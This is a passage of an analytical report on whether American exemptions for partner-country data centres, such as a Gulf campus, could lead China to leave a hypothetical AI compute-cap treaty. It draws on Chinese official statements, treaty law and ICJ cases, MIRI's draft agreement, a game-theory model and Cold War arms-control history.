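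In the days after China accused Washington of going back on leaders' understandings, its behaviour was milder than the accusation, and it kept dealing with Trump. Xi still met him in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. On 23 November reporters asked Guo about Trump's remark that he wanted to sell China only less advanced chips, and whether Beijing was in talks to buy them. Guo replied that China had already made its position on US export controls clear, according to Global Times.

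### Who the complaints are about

Most of the official complaints concern China's own exclusion. When Xi objects to overstretched national security, or Guo to the suppression of China's high-tech industries, they are complaining that Washington withholds something from China. These complaints don't depend on how the United States treats its allies.

Guo's remark about trade with other countries is a different grievance. It presents the partner country as a victim alongside China, because a data centre operator in Malaysia and Chinese customers want to do business and Washington obstructs them. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, developed the point in a Global Times interview about the rule, predicting that the rule would raise the cost of building a digital economy in Southeast Asia.

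Complaints about favours to American partners are rarer. Mao came closest, on 16 November, when reporters asked her about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had reportedly signed with nine countries. She said there should be no ideological dividing lines and no "exclusive groupings", which recalls the 2023 Initiative. She objected to the exclusion of others but did not criticise what the nine countries would receive.

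The sharpest comment on unequal treatment came from an academic, Chen Hong of East China Normal University. He told Global Times that the rule was discriminatory because it kept an exemption for eligible US companies while imposing stricter conditions on companies from elsewhere. He thought this showed that Washington was also pursuing commercial interests and technological dominance. His inference is reasonable, and the mixed motives behind the UAE's promotion in July support it. But Chen was comparing American companies with all others, so an Emirati or Malaysian competitor could make the same complaint.

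In these statements, Chinese officials do not object to data centres in the Gulf, Israel or Europe as such, though they may have done so on other occasions or in private. A spokesperson could draw on the statements to argue that the rules of an AI limits agreement are unequal, but not that an Emirati or French data centre threatens China. Beijing could develop a security argument later, but it would be less convincing if China first used it on the day it wanted to leave the agreement.

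Beijing also has reasons to be careful with the Gulf states. In July 2026 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced plans for AI cooperation centres with several groups of countries, including the Arab League, to which Saudi Arabia and the UAE belong, and BRICS, which the UAE joined in 2024. Denouncing the Abu Dhabi campus would offend a government that China is trying to win over. Chinese companies might also have wanted to rent chips there. Criticising Israel would probably do Beijing less harm, but the data centres announced there are too small to support a strong complaint about favouritism.

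China's objection to "long-arm jurisdiction" could work against it. If a Gulf company trained above the cap and Beijing demanded that Washington stop it, the obvious American tool would be a threat to cut off the company's chips. Guo condemned that kind of control over foreign data centres in November. China could avoid the contradiction by complaining only when an American laboratory was the customer, or by taking the matter to an inspection body that the host country had accepted. It might also accept the contradiction. Triolo observed that Beijing was building its own extraterritorial export controls that mirror the American ones.

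### Disagreements among Chinese commentators

The commentators Global Times quoted in November all condemned the rule, which is unsurprising in a state-run newspaper, but their arguments have different implications for a treaty.

Chen thought domestic politics had driven the rule. The Commerce Department was under attack from Congress and from within the government, and wanted to prove it had not gone soft on China. If he is right, an exemption could equally be a product of American infighting, and Beijing would have less reason to read it as part of a plan. Ma saw continual escalation, in which Washington could call any normal commercial channel a "security loophole". A government that accepted his view would expect the United States to keep rewriting its commitments, and would give it little benefit of the doubt over a Gulf campus.

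Chen also argued that the United States could raise China's costs but not cap its growth, since competition in AI depends on algorithms, efficiency and ecosystems as well as chips. If China can progress with fewer chips than its rivals, additional chips in Abu Dhabi should worry it less, and it would have a weaker strategic reason to break an agreement over compute in US partner countries. An exemption could still be unfair, and China could still use it to justify breaking the agreement publicly.

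Others have written in a more cooperative tone. Liu (2025), in *A new paradigm*, presented the 2025 Action Plan as a joint initiative of China and global partners, and Liang (2025), in *Column*, found broad international consensus in it. Both were promoting a Chinese text in Chinese state media, so their optimism is no more independent than Chen's indignation. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, has argued that Beijing and Washington can build AI safety despite mutual distrust. On that view, a favour to an American partner would add to existing tensions but would not have to end cooperation. None of these commentators was discussing an exemption from a treaty cap, so their views show only that Beijing could respond to one in several ways while keeping to its official vocabulary.

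### From complaint to decision

Official statements are good evidence of which arguments a government has ready. China has already told foreign audiences that AI needs equal rules, that exclusive groupings are wrong and that Washington disregards understandings reached by leaders. A spokesperson could quickly combine these claims into a case against an American exemption. Because much of this is already settled policy, the case would sound like an established position.

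These statements are much weaker evidence about what would cause China to leave an agreement, partly because officials use the same language about major and minor disputes. In July 2026 the Trump administration said it would shorten visas for foreign journalists. Lin Jian, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, called the change discriminatory, said it seriously violated a consensus on media issues that the two countries had reached in 2021, and reserved the right to take reciprocal countermeasures.

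A routine protest is weak evidence that Beijing is about to break an agreement. Suppose Chinese officials would protest publicly in 95% of cases where Beijing was about to break one and in 90% of cases where it meant to stay. An observer who had put the chance of a break at 10% should raise it only to about 10.5% after a protest. These percentages are invented, but the estimate will barely move whenever protests are almost as common in the harmless cases as in the serious ones. If Beijing did leave, its stated reason would not show why, since it could cite the Gulf campus whatever the true cause.

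Some statements would be more informative because China would not make them routinely. The Commerce Ministry's threat in November was at least conditional. Observers would learn more from a deadline, or from a formal complaint to a treaty body, which would commit China to a particular account of the facts. They would also learn more from a public denunciation of a named Emirati data centre, because Beijing would have to accept the damage to its relations with Abu Dhabi.

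## What treaty law would permit

China could lawfully leave an AI limits agreement without alleging a breach, as long as the treaty had a standard withdrawal clause. It would need a legal case about a Gulf data centre only if it wanted to stop complying sooner than the clause allowed, or to escape conditions attached to leaving. The strength of that case would depend mostly on what the United States had promised. Most leniency toward partners would be lawful if Washington had promised only to restrain its own training, but much of it would be a breach if Washington had also promised to control chip transfers and enforce the cap against others.

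### Leaving without proving a breach

The usual withdrawal clause comes from arms control. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, lets a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The member must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state what the events were. Other governments can dispute its reasons, as they did when North Korea invoked the article, but the member does not have to show that anyone broke the treaty.

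The events also do not have to be the other side's doing. In December 2001 the United States gave notice under a similar clause that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Russian missile defences. It cited other states and groups that were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and did not accuse Russia of a violation. China could give similar notice, citing a campus in Abu Dhabi without accusing the United States of a violation.

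Leaving would be harder if the drafters omitted an exit clause. Under Article 56 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets default rules for treaties, a state can withdraw from such a treaty only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give twelve months' notice.

A withdrawing state must follow the limits until its notice expires, which could put it at a real disadvantage when training is fast. In twelve months, 100,000 H100s could complete about a dozen runs of 10²⁶ operations. A government that feared a rival's partner would have reason to look for a faster way to leave the agreement.

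### Grounds that need proof

China joined the Vienna Convention in 1997, while the United States signed it but never ratified it. Even so, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, has treated Articles 60 to 62, on breach, impossibility and changed circumstances, as largely customary law, which also applies to non-members such as the United States.

Article 60 deals with material breach, meaning either a repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. In a two-party treaty, a material breach lets the other party suspend the treaty or end it. A treaty with more members offers narrower options:

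- All the other parties, if they agree unanimously, may suspend or end the treaty, either with the offender alone or for everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.
- Any party except the offender may suspend its own obligations if the treaty is of a kind where one member's material breach "radically changes the position of every party". The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafted the article, had disarmament treaties in mind.

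The last rule suits a training cap, because China can't obey a cap toward Japan while ignoring it toward France. A serious breach by one European member could therefore allow China to suspend the cap altogether, even if the United States had kept every promise. But the breach would have to be large enough to change every member's position. A training run for Arabic-language schools that exceeded the cap by 5% would be far too small.

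Article 62 lets a state leave or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. China would struggle to meet the last condition, because a campus in Abu Dhabi would make the cap less valuable to China without changing China's own obligations.

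Countermeasures, by contrast, leave the treaty in force. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state commits in response to another state's unlawful act, to make that state comply. The Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility require the injured state to demand compliance first, aim the measure at the responsible state, keep it proportionate and stop once that state complies. The measure should also be reversible as far as possible. China could withhold inspection data and hand it over later, but training a model above the cap would be much harder to reverse, because China's engineers would remember what they had learned even if the model were deleted.

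Breach and changed circumstances don't let a state leave immediately either. Article 65 requires the state to notify the other parties of its claim and wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If another party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. Under Article 45, a state can also lose its claim if it carries on as normal once it knows the facts. If China knew about the Gulf campus for two years and kept exchanging inspectors as usual, Washington would argue that China had accepted the situation.

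### What Hungary and Greece failed to prove

Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped most of its share of the work in 1989, citing environmental dangers, and Czechoslovakia began building a substitute on its own territory that would divert most of the river. On 19 May 1992 Hungary announced that it would end the treaty six days later. In *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the ICJ held that the treaty was still in force.

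Hungary had argued that circumstances had changed fundamentally because communism had fallen, the project had become less profitable and environmental knowledge had advanced. The Court replied that the political system was not closely enough tied to the treaty's purpose, that lower profits did not radically transform what each side had to do, and that the parties could have foreseen advances in knowledge. It said the plea should apply only in exceptional cases. A Chinese complaint that partner compute had made the cap a worse bargain would resemble Hungary's argument about profits. China would also struggle to call the growth of Gulf data centres unforeseen after the announcements of 2025.

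Hungary's claim of material breach failed partly because of its timing. The Court found that Czechoslovakia could lawfully build the substitute and broke the treaty only when it diverted the water in October 1992, five months after Hungary's notice of termination. Hungary had also breached the treaty first. By the same reasoning, China could not end a training cap just because a large data center was being built in Abu Dhabi. It would have to wait until someone trained above the limit, unless the treaty also restricted data centers or chips.

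The Court added that, under the law of treaties, only a breach of the treaty itself can justify ending it. China's complaint that the November 2026 chip rule went against "understandings" between the two sides would therefore not justify ending an AI cap, even if the complaint was sound, because breaking an understanding about trade would not breach the cap. The broken understanding might justify countermeasures if it was legally binding.

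The Court also found that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube was too drastic to be a lawful countermeasure, because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river. The treaty remained in force even though both states had broken it.

The second case concerned a dispute over a country's name. In 1995 Greece promised not to object if what is now North Macedonia joined international organisations under the provisional name "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". Greece objected to its admission to NATO in 2008, and North Macedonia sued. Greece replied that North Macedonia had broken the agreement first. It argued that this breach was material, that it justified a countermeasure, and that it excused Greece under the exceptio, an older doctrine that one party need not perform if the other has not.

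All three arguments failed in *Application of the Interim Accord of 13 September 1995* (2011). The Court found that Greece had proved only one of the several breaches it alleged. Its neighbour's army had used a banned symbol in 2004, and stopped that year after Greece complained. The Court held that this breach was not material, and that Greece had not shown that its objection four years later was a response to it.

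China would therefore need to show that it was responding to the American breach. A formal complaint naming the site and the article, followed by suspension if nothing changed, would help prove this. A government that left for strategic reasons and then searched for a violation could use it as a public justification, but legally it would be in Greece's position.

The Court did not decide whether the exceptio still exists. In a separate opinion, Judge Bruno Simma argued that Article 60 had absorbed the doctrine and that it no longer existed outside that article. *Reactions to Non-Performance of Treaties in International Law* (2012) reviewed the dispute and concluded that the doctrine might still have a limited role. The exceptio would appeal to Beijing because it might excuse non-performance without proof of a material breach, but China would be taking a considerable risk by relying on it.

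### What the draft AI treaties contain

No existing AI treaty would settle the question. The only binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention, opened for signature in 2024 and creates no duties specific to general-purpose models, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Detailed limits exist only in proposals that no government has adopted.

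*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) mainly restricts members' own conduct. Under its general obligations, they agree not to develop AI systems beyond a set amount of computing power. That promise alone would allow the United States to say nothing while a country outside the treaty exceeded the cap, as long as the United States stayed within it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) went much further. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI until it is safe. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) describes the same fifteen articles.

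The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the cap imagined so far. The chips that Washington authorised for G42 in 2025 could pass that limit in about ten hours. Scher and colleagues described the draft's numbers as best guesses and acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

Under the draft, members may not sell AI chips to non-member countries without authorisation from the treaty's technical body, which would normally refuse. Members also promise to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop dangerous AI development in those countries, though they do not have to help look for it. Non-members could still rent chips in member countries, but inspectors would monitor those chips.

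Members may buy chips after giving 14 days' notice and getting the technical body's approval, but any training run above 10²² operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If the UAE joined, China could block every such run in Abu Dhabi. The technical body may allow exceptions for runs above the ban's threshold based on the activity, not the country. Safe purposes such as medical technology or self-driving cars could qualify, unless Washington or Beijing vetoes the exception.

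Enforcement against members is weaker. An executive council that includes the United States and China must approve any special inspection of a suspected site, and it acts by consensus. It apparently also needs consensus to find that someone has violated the treaty. Washington could therefore block both an inspection of a French data centre and a finding against France. The promise not to impede enforcement covers only measures against non-members, so the draft would in some ways make it easier to protect a partner inside the treaty than one outside it.

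China would also have a drastic option under Article XII, which allows any member to take "Protective Actions" against a state that is trying to develop superintelligence, including sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. The draft presumes that unauthorised training above its limits has this aim, and other members promise not to retaliate. Taken literally, these articles would give China more support for disabling the Abu Dhabi campus than for leaving the treaty over it. The legality of an attack would be doubtful under the UN Charter, which allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with Security Council approval.

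The draft's exit clause copies the "supreme interests" wording and requires twelve months' notice. Unlike the NPT, it also requires the departing state to use those twelve months to remove its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory, or make them permanently unusable. An earlier version, *Article XV* on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, had an international agency supervise this. The November 2025 text also gives members of the executive council a role, so American officials could help oversee the dismantling of Chinese data centres. China could leave without proving a breach, but it would lose most of its AI industry, so suspension over an American breach would look far more attractive than withdrawal.

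### Four exemptions under two kinds of promise

The same American favour can be lawful under one treaty and a breach under another:

| Exemption | The US promised only its own restraint | The US also promised to control transfers and enforce the cap |
|---|---|---|
| An annex that China signed | No breach | No breach while the site stays within the annex |
| A partner outside the treaty | No breach, unless the US is evading its own cap | Unapproved chip sales are a US breach |
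| A member that breaks the cap and that Washington shields | The partner's breach only | The partner's breach, and probably a US breach |
| US chips that take a member over the limit | The partner's breach; the US shares responsibility only if it knowingly helped | A US breach if the sale lacked approval or deliveries continued after the violation became known |

China would have very little basis for breaking the agreement over a site covered by an annex it had signed, unless the site had exceeded the annex's terms. China could not easily plead changed circumstances either, because the annex would prove that both sides had expected large runs there.

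Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, an AI treaty would create no duties for a US partner outside it (a "third State") without that partner's consent. American chip sales to the partner would be lawful unless the treaty restricted them. MIRI's draft does restrict them, so each unapproved shipment would be a breach by the United States. A large shipment would probably be a material breach, because keeping chips away from non-members is central to the draft's purpose.

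Taiwan would be an awkward version of this case because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but Beijing would not accept its signature as a state. Scher and colleagues suggested that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

China would have a better argument if the customer were American. MIRI's draft forbids each member to let "any entity within its jurisdiction" exceed the limits, and lawyers could argue about whether a Californian company working in Abu Dhabi is within US jurisdiction. Even without such wording, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention requires states to perform treaties in good faith, and in the Danube case the ICJ took this to mean that a treaty's purpose should prevail over its literal application. The United States would find it hard to defend letting an American company do training in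 Abu Dhabi that the treaty forbids in Texas. A non-circumvention clause, like the one in the 1979 SALT II treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, would make a breach easier to prove.

Shielding is more complicated because it involves two states. China might be able to suspend its own obligations if the partner's breach was serious enough. But it could not call an American vote against an inspection a breach unless the United States had promised to help enforce the cap or not to obstruct others from doing so. If the United States had made such a promise, it could not use the council's decision as a defense. Greece tried a similar defense, arguing that the dispute was really about a decision by NATO, but the Court judged Greece's own objection separately.

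Under MIRI's draft, failing to report another country's run might also be a breach. A member that discovers a run above the limits must report it to the technical body and halt it, and the clause does not specify whose run. On a broad reading, American officials who knew about the imagined Gulf run should have reported it even if the Gulf state had acted alone.

US responsibility for an ally's violation involving American chips would depend largely on what Washington knew and when. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles make a state responsible for knowingly helping another state commit an unlawful act, if the act would also be unlawful for the helper. Selling 50,000 chips to a member that later broke the cap without warning would not meet that test, but continuing deliveries after inspectors had reported the violation might. The rule would not help China against a supplier to a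 non-member, because the non-member's training would not be unlawful.

### Drafting around the problem

Negotiators who saw these disputes coming could try to settle them in the text.

A treaty could count partners' compute under the American cap. This would require a limit on each side's total computing power, because a limit on individual training runs sets no total to count partners' chips against. If the treaty allowed the United States the equivalent of 10 million H100s, for example, 500,000 in Abu Dhabi would use up 5% of the allowance, which would give Washington a reason to restrain its partner. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 similarly set one limit for the whole British Empire, and Australia sank its only battlecruiser in 1924 to help meet it. But Australia had taken part in the negotiations as a member of the Empire, whereas France would be unlikely to accept a share of an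 American quota. The UAE would be difficult to assign to either side, since it works closely with Washington and belongs to BRICS alongside China.

A treaty could also offer exemptions to any country that meets published criteria. For example, it might allow larger runs at any site with permanent inspectors and a fixed ceiling on its chips. The main objection is that governments can write neutral-sounding criteria that only their friends satisfy. If the treaty required "effective cooperation with suppliers", for instance, the supplier would judge whether a country had cooperated, and Washington already gives the UAE credit for military help and investment. MIRI's draft allows lighter physical inspection of sensitive sites, but Scher and colleagues warned that different treatment might hurt the agreement if members saw it as unfair.

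Fair criteria would not solve the safety problem either. A commenter in *international treaty for global compute caps*, an online discussion of the 2023 draft, objected to a related proposal to exempt a multinational research consortium, arguing that nobody knows how to build very advanced AI safely, so it does not matter who builds it. If that is right, even an exemption equally open to everyone would allow the dangerous development that the cap is meant to prevent.

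Equal partner allowances would be simpler. Washington and Beijing could each distribute the same amount of extra computing power among their partners, so the United States could give some to the UAE and China could give some to Pakistan. But the two allowances might differ greatly in value, because Gulf states can pay for hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, while Chinese suppliers may have few advanced chips to spare. Countries aligned with neither side would also have to choose one to get a share.

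Finally, the treaty could let an independent panel decide whether a partner had broken the cap and whether the United States was responsible. This would address shielding most directly, because the United States could not veto a finding. Both governments would probably reject it for the same reason. The United States ended its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction after Nicaragua sued it in the 1980s, and China rejected the 2016 arbitration ruling on the South China Sea. Judge Xue Hanqin, the Chinese member of the ICJ, dissented in the Greek case partly because she feared a ruling would harden both sides' positions, though judges do not speak for their governments.

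A panel would also have to be much faster than the Court, which took three years over the Greek case and more than four over the Danube case. A training run of 10²⁶ operations could finish in a month. The two governments might find it easier to accept a panel that only published facts, within a week or two of a complaint. It could establish who had trained the model and whose chips they had used, and leave the governments to argue about the consequences.

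## When partner compute would change the balance of power

China might drop the limits, even without legal grounds, if keeping them left it worse off than a race would. Partner compute could have that effect only if the United States could use it and it hurt China more under the cap than without one. A small model with invented numbers makes the reasoning easier to follow.

### A worked example

Suppose a treaty caps the total computing power of the United States and China at 100 units each, unlike the earlier limit, which applied to single training runs. American partners hold another 40 units outside the cap, and the United States can redirect a share of them, s, to work it would otherwise have to do within its own 100.

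In this repeated game, the two governments decide every year whether to keep to the limits. China gets 3 points for each year of mutual restraint. If it cheats, it gets 5 points for one year, because the United States takes a year to find out. After that, both sides race and China gets 1 point a year.

China's best choice depends on how much it cares about later years. Call this weight δ, so that a point next year is worth δ points today, a point the year after is worth δ², and so on. The two options are then worth:

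- Restraint: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- Cheating: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Restraint is worth at least as much as cheating if a government values next year's benefits at half or more of this year's (δ ≥ 0.5). A government with a lower δ would cheat.

Now suppose that each redirected unit lowers a restrained China's payoff by 0.05 points a year. Its yearly payoff from restraint is then c = 3 − 0.05 × 40s, and it should keep to the limits if δ is at least (5 − c)/4.

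If Washington redirects none of the partner compute, c stays at 3 and the required weight at 0.5. If it redirects a quarter of it, or 10 units, c falls to 2.5 and the required weight rises to 0.625. If it redirects all 40 units, c falls to 1 and the required weight reaches 1.0. Restraint then yields no more than the race, so any government that discounted the future even slightly would break the agreement to get the 5 points.

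The weight also reflects doubts about whether the agreement will last. Suppose Chinese leaders valued next year's benefits at 90% of this year's, but saw a 30% chance each year that a new American president or an unrelated crisis would end the agreement. Their δ would be 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. They would still keep to the limits if Washington redirected 10 units, but an eleventh would lead them to cheat. China might therefore break the agreement over an exemption it would have tolerated had it been confident the agreement would last.

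### Partner compute would exist in a race too

The example is seriously flawed because it counts the redirected units as a disadvantage to China only while China keeps to the limits. If a race began, the data centres in Abu Dhabi and Paris would still exist, and American laboratories could still rent them.

Suppose instead that redirecting 10 units lowers China's payoff by half a point a year whatever China does. It would then get 2.5 from restraint, 4.5 from cheating and 0.5 from the race. The required weight is (4.5 − 2.5)/(4.5 − 0.5), which is 0.5 again. The exemption makes China worse off, but leaving the agreement would not recover the loss. China might bargain harder or demand something in return, but it would have no new strategic reason to leave.

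In general, if partner compute takes r points from China under restraint, t points in the year it cheats and p points in each year of a race, the required weight becomes (2 + r − t)/(4 + p − t). As long as a year of cheating still gives China more points than a year of racing, this weight is above 0.5 only when r is larger than the average of t and p, because at a weight of 0.5 the year of cheating counts as much as all the years of racing. An exemption therefore gives China a strategic reason to leave only if it hurts a restrained China more than an unrestrained one.

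| Effect of partner compute | Restraint | Cheating | Race | Required weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 units hurt only a restrained China | 2.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 40 units hurt only a restrained China | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 units hurt China equally in all cases | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Partner compute hurts China most in a race | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.44 |

In the last row, Washington might redirect far more partner compute in a race, because it would no longer have to pretend that this compute was separate from its own. That would give China another reason to keep the agreement. Partner compute could also lower the payoff from cheating by giving the United States spare capacity to respond quickly. If that payoff fell from 5 to 4 and nothing else changed, the required weight would fall to a third.

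There is also a good argument that partner compute matters more under a cap than in a race, because a cap keeps both powers small and so makes anything outside it relatively large. With both at their caps and no partner compute, China has half of the two powers' total. Adding 40 units to the American side cuts China's share to 42%. If the United States would instead build 300 units in a race and China 150, China's share would be 33%, and the same 40 units would cut it only to 31%. Partner compute therefore hurts China more under the cap if influence or security depends on the share, but equally in both cases if it depends on the absolute gap.

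Which effect is larger depends mainly on how much partner compute Washington could use while officially keeping to the limits.

### Who controls the machines

Redirectable compute is the part of partner compute that American laboratories could use for work the cap restricts at home, soon enough to affect the balance of power. It could be much smaller than total partner compute, because partners have their own uses for their chips and may not want to cooperate with Washington.

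Ownership gives a rough first estimate. If the imaginary 40 units were split as in the UAE's 2025 deal, American companies would own 32 and G42 would own 8. Redirecting the 32 would raise the required weight to 0.9 in the simple version of the game, compared with 0.6 for G42's 8. Under a treaty that counted American companies' machines abroad as American, only G42's units would remain outside the cap.

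But the chips' legal owner may not decide how they are used. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, published soon after the deals, noted that G42 might own the entire Abu Dhabi cluster while American companies had exclusive rights to rent their part of it. In that case, Chinese analysts who counted only American-owned chips would find none in the cluster, even though American companies would be using most of its chips.

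The host government also has power over the site. According to Just Security, Gulf states that became unhappy with the deals could freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips. Washington could limit or withdraw export licences, which would stop new deliveries but would not recover the machines already installed. If AI became more important, a host government would have more reason to keep its chips for itself, so compute that could be redirected in the first year might no longer be available by the fifth.

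Some US partners might refuse to let Washington use their data centres to get around a treaty with China, which could reassure Beijing somewhat. The UAE might refuse because it also has ties to China. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* described the UAE and Saudi Arabia as non-allies that are willing to hedge between the two powers. In 2025 the UAE's government services platform ran on cloud services from Tencent, a Chinese company. G42 had sold its stakes in Chinese companies such as ByteDance in 2024, but control of them passed to another investment vehicle under the same Emirati national security adviser. France might refuse too, since it wants a French AI industry and has little reason to give up its chips for an American one.

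### Remote access and speed

American laboratories could rent a partner's data centre remotely, or they could let the partner train a model and then take a copy of it. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send to California in about half an hour. So even a model that a Gulf company trained for its own purposes could help an American laboratory.

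China would find this hard to monitor. Satellite images can show a data centre and its power lines, but not who its customers are. American chip suppliers now have to check who those customers are, but they answer to BIS. The US would therefore know s much better than China, which would have to guess.

Suspected redirection can do as much damage to the agreement as actual redirection. In the example, a 25% chance each year that the United States was redirecting all 40 units would lower China's average payoff exactly as much as the certain redirection of 10. Even if the United States redirected nothing, China could still break the agreement if it thought redirection was likely enough. In that case, inspectors who reported what the machines were doing would help both countries.

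Whether China could safely wait depends on how quickly and visibly partner compute could be redirected. If a full redirection took a year and inspectors could watch it happen, China could keep to the limits and leave only if the work began. The exemption would give it reason to stay alert, but little reason to leave early. If the switch took a week and nobody outside could see it, waiting would be riskier, because China might not learn about the new American model until training was over.

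Some compute could be switched to new work faster than the rest. A large training cluster that finishes one job can start another for a different customer almost immediately. Chips running AI services for millions of paying users are harder to free, since the operator would have to break contracts or let its service slow down. Chips spread over many small sites are less useful for one large training run, because the chips in such a run have to exchange data constantly. A Gulf campus built for training would therefore worry China more than the same number of chips in ordinary European cloud data centres.

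### Growth outside the cap and China's own partners

The example held partner compute at 40 units, but a real exemption might not cap it. If partners doubled their compute every year, they would have 160 units after two years, while China would still have 100. Washington could then get 40 units by redirecting only a quarter of that partner compute, which would raise the required weight from 0.625 to 1.0 in the simple version of the game.

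If both governments saw this coming, the agreement might fail well before then. Once they expected a race in two years whatever they did, China would have less to lose by cheating next year. The United States would expect that and have less reason to keep to the limits next year, which would weaken both sides' reasons to keep to them now. Governments rarely reason this strictly, and they could renegotiate in the meantime. But China might find a fixed exemption, even a fairly large one, easier to accept than a small one that grows.

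The earlier objection also applies to growth. Partners would probably build in a race too, so the question is whether the cap would make them build more than they would in a race. It might, if it diverted chips and investment from Texas to Abu Dhabi. Nvidia could still get as many chips made but would have fewer American customers, and a foreign exemption would let it sell the chips abroad instead.

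China could respond by using its own partners' compute. If it could redirect 10 units from a friendly country while the United States redirected 10 from the Gulf, the two would cancel out and the required weight would return to 0.5. In 2025 China could not do this on a large scale. Just Security cited public estimates that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would produce about 400,000 of Huawei's AI chips that year, probably too few for China's own needs. The first announced deployment of these chips abroad, in Malaysia, involved 3,000.

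A cap could ease that shortage, because Chinese companies at their limit would stop buying. Chinese factories could then export the surplus to Pakistan or another partner outside the treaty. That might restore the balance, but both powers' partners would be building compute as fast as they could, so the agreement would have shifted the race to those countries without slowing it.

### The submarines of 1972

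American and Soviet negotiators argued over a similar problem for decades, so there is some record of how a superpower behaves when its rival's allies hold weapons outside a treaty. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* noted that it was hard to agree on what counted as equal forces, partly because the United States had to defend allies overseas, while the Soviet Union's allies were its neighbours.

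The 1972 Interim Agreement froze the number of US and Soviet long-range missile launchers. Its protocol, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, allowed the United States up to 44 modern missile submarines with 710 launchers, and the Soviet Union up to 62 with 950 launchers. British and French submarines did not count towards either total.

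On 17 May, nine days before the signing, the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov formally stated that the Soviet Union would accept up to 50 modern submarines with 800 launchers for the United States and its NATO allies together. Since the United States had 41 submarines with 656 launchers, this left 9 submarines and 144 launchers for Britain and France. If the allies exceeded the number they had in service or under construction at the signing, Moscow claimed the right to a corresponding increase. It also wanted later talks to deal with American submarine bases abroad.

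The American negotiator, Gerard Smith, replied a week later that the United States did "not accept the validity of the considerations" in the statement. Both men repeated their positions on 26 May, and their leaders signed the agreement the same day.

The Soviet Union demanded the right to match any British and French submarines above nine, failed to get American consent and signed anyway. Britain and France stayed within nine during the five years of the agreement, so nobody found out whether Moscow would have acted on its claim. Allied forces may have helped Moscow obtain its higher ceiling, since Semenov called the agreed numbers a partial compensation for the imbalance in submarines. But the higher ceiling has other explanations, since the Soviet Union was building submarines quickly at the time and the United States was ahead in bombers and in missiles with several warheads.

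Washington used the same method on 9 May, when Smith declared that a failure to agree on fuller limits within five years could jeopardise American supreme interests and would be a basis for leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the two sides signed together with the Interim Agreement. The five years passed without such an agreement, and the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty until 2002. A government that announces in advance what would justify its departure may only be keeping the option open. If China attached a statement about Gulf data centres to an AI treaty, it would not necessarily leave when the conditions in the statement were met.

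### SALT II and circumvention

The next treaty, SALT II, gave Moscow some of what it wanted, in vague terms. In Article XII, each side promised not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner" (Federation of American Scientists, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*). The treaty's limits, starting at 2,400 missile launchers and bombers for each side, still excluded British and French forces.

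Soviet negotiators had also wanted a promise not to transfer weapons. A joint draft of November 1975, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, had separate articles on circumvention and transfers. The treaty that Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979 kept only the article on circumvention.

European governments had worried about such restrictions. The Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II* traced the first public signs of their concern to a NATO meeting in December 1977, where a major fear was that the agreements would stop Washington from giving them cruise missile technology. After the signing, the United States told its allies that Article XII would not affect existing cooperation or rule out helping them modernise their forces. Article XII could therefore reassure Moscow only to the extent that Moscow read it differently from Washington.

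The disagreement became public in January 1984, when the Soviet government accused the United States of circumventing SALT II by placing new medium-range missiles in Western Europe. These were American missiles on allied soil that could reach Soviet targets, which makes them a fairly close parallel to American-operated chips in Abu Dhabi. Washington answered that the missiles' range put them outside the treaty's limits. The Soviet Union did not use the accusation as a reason to abandon those limits.

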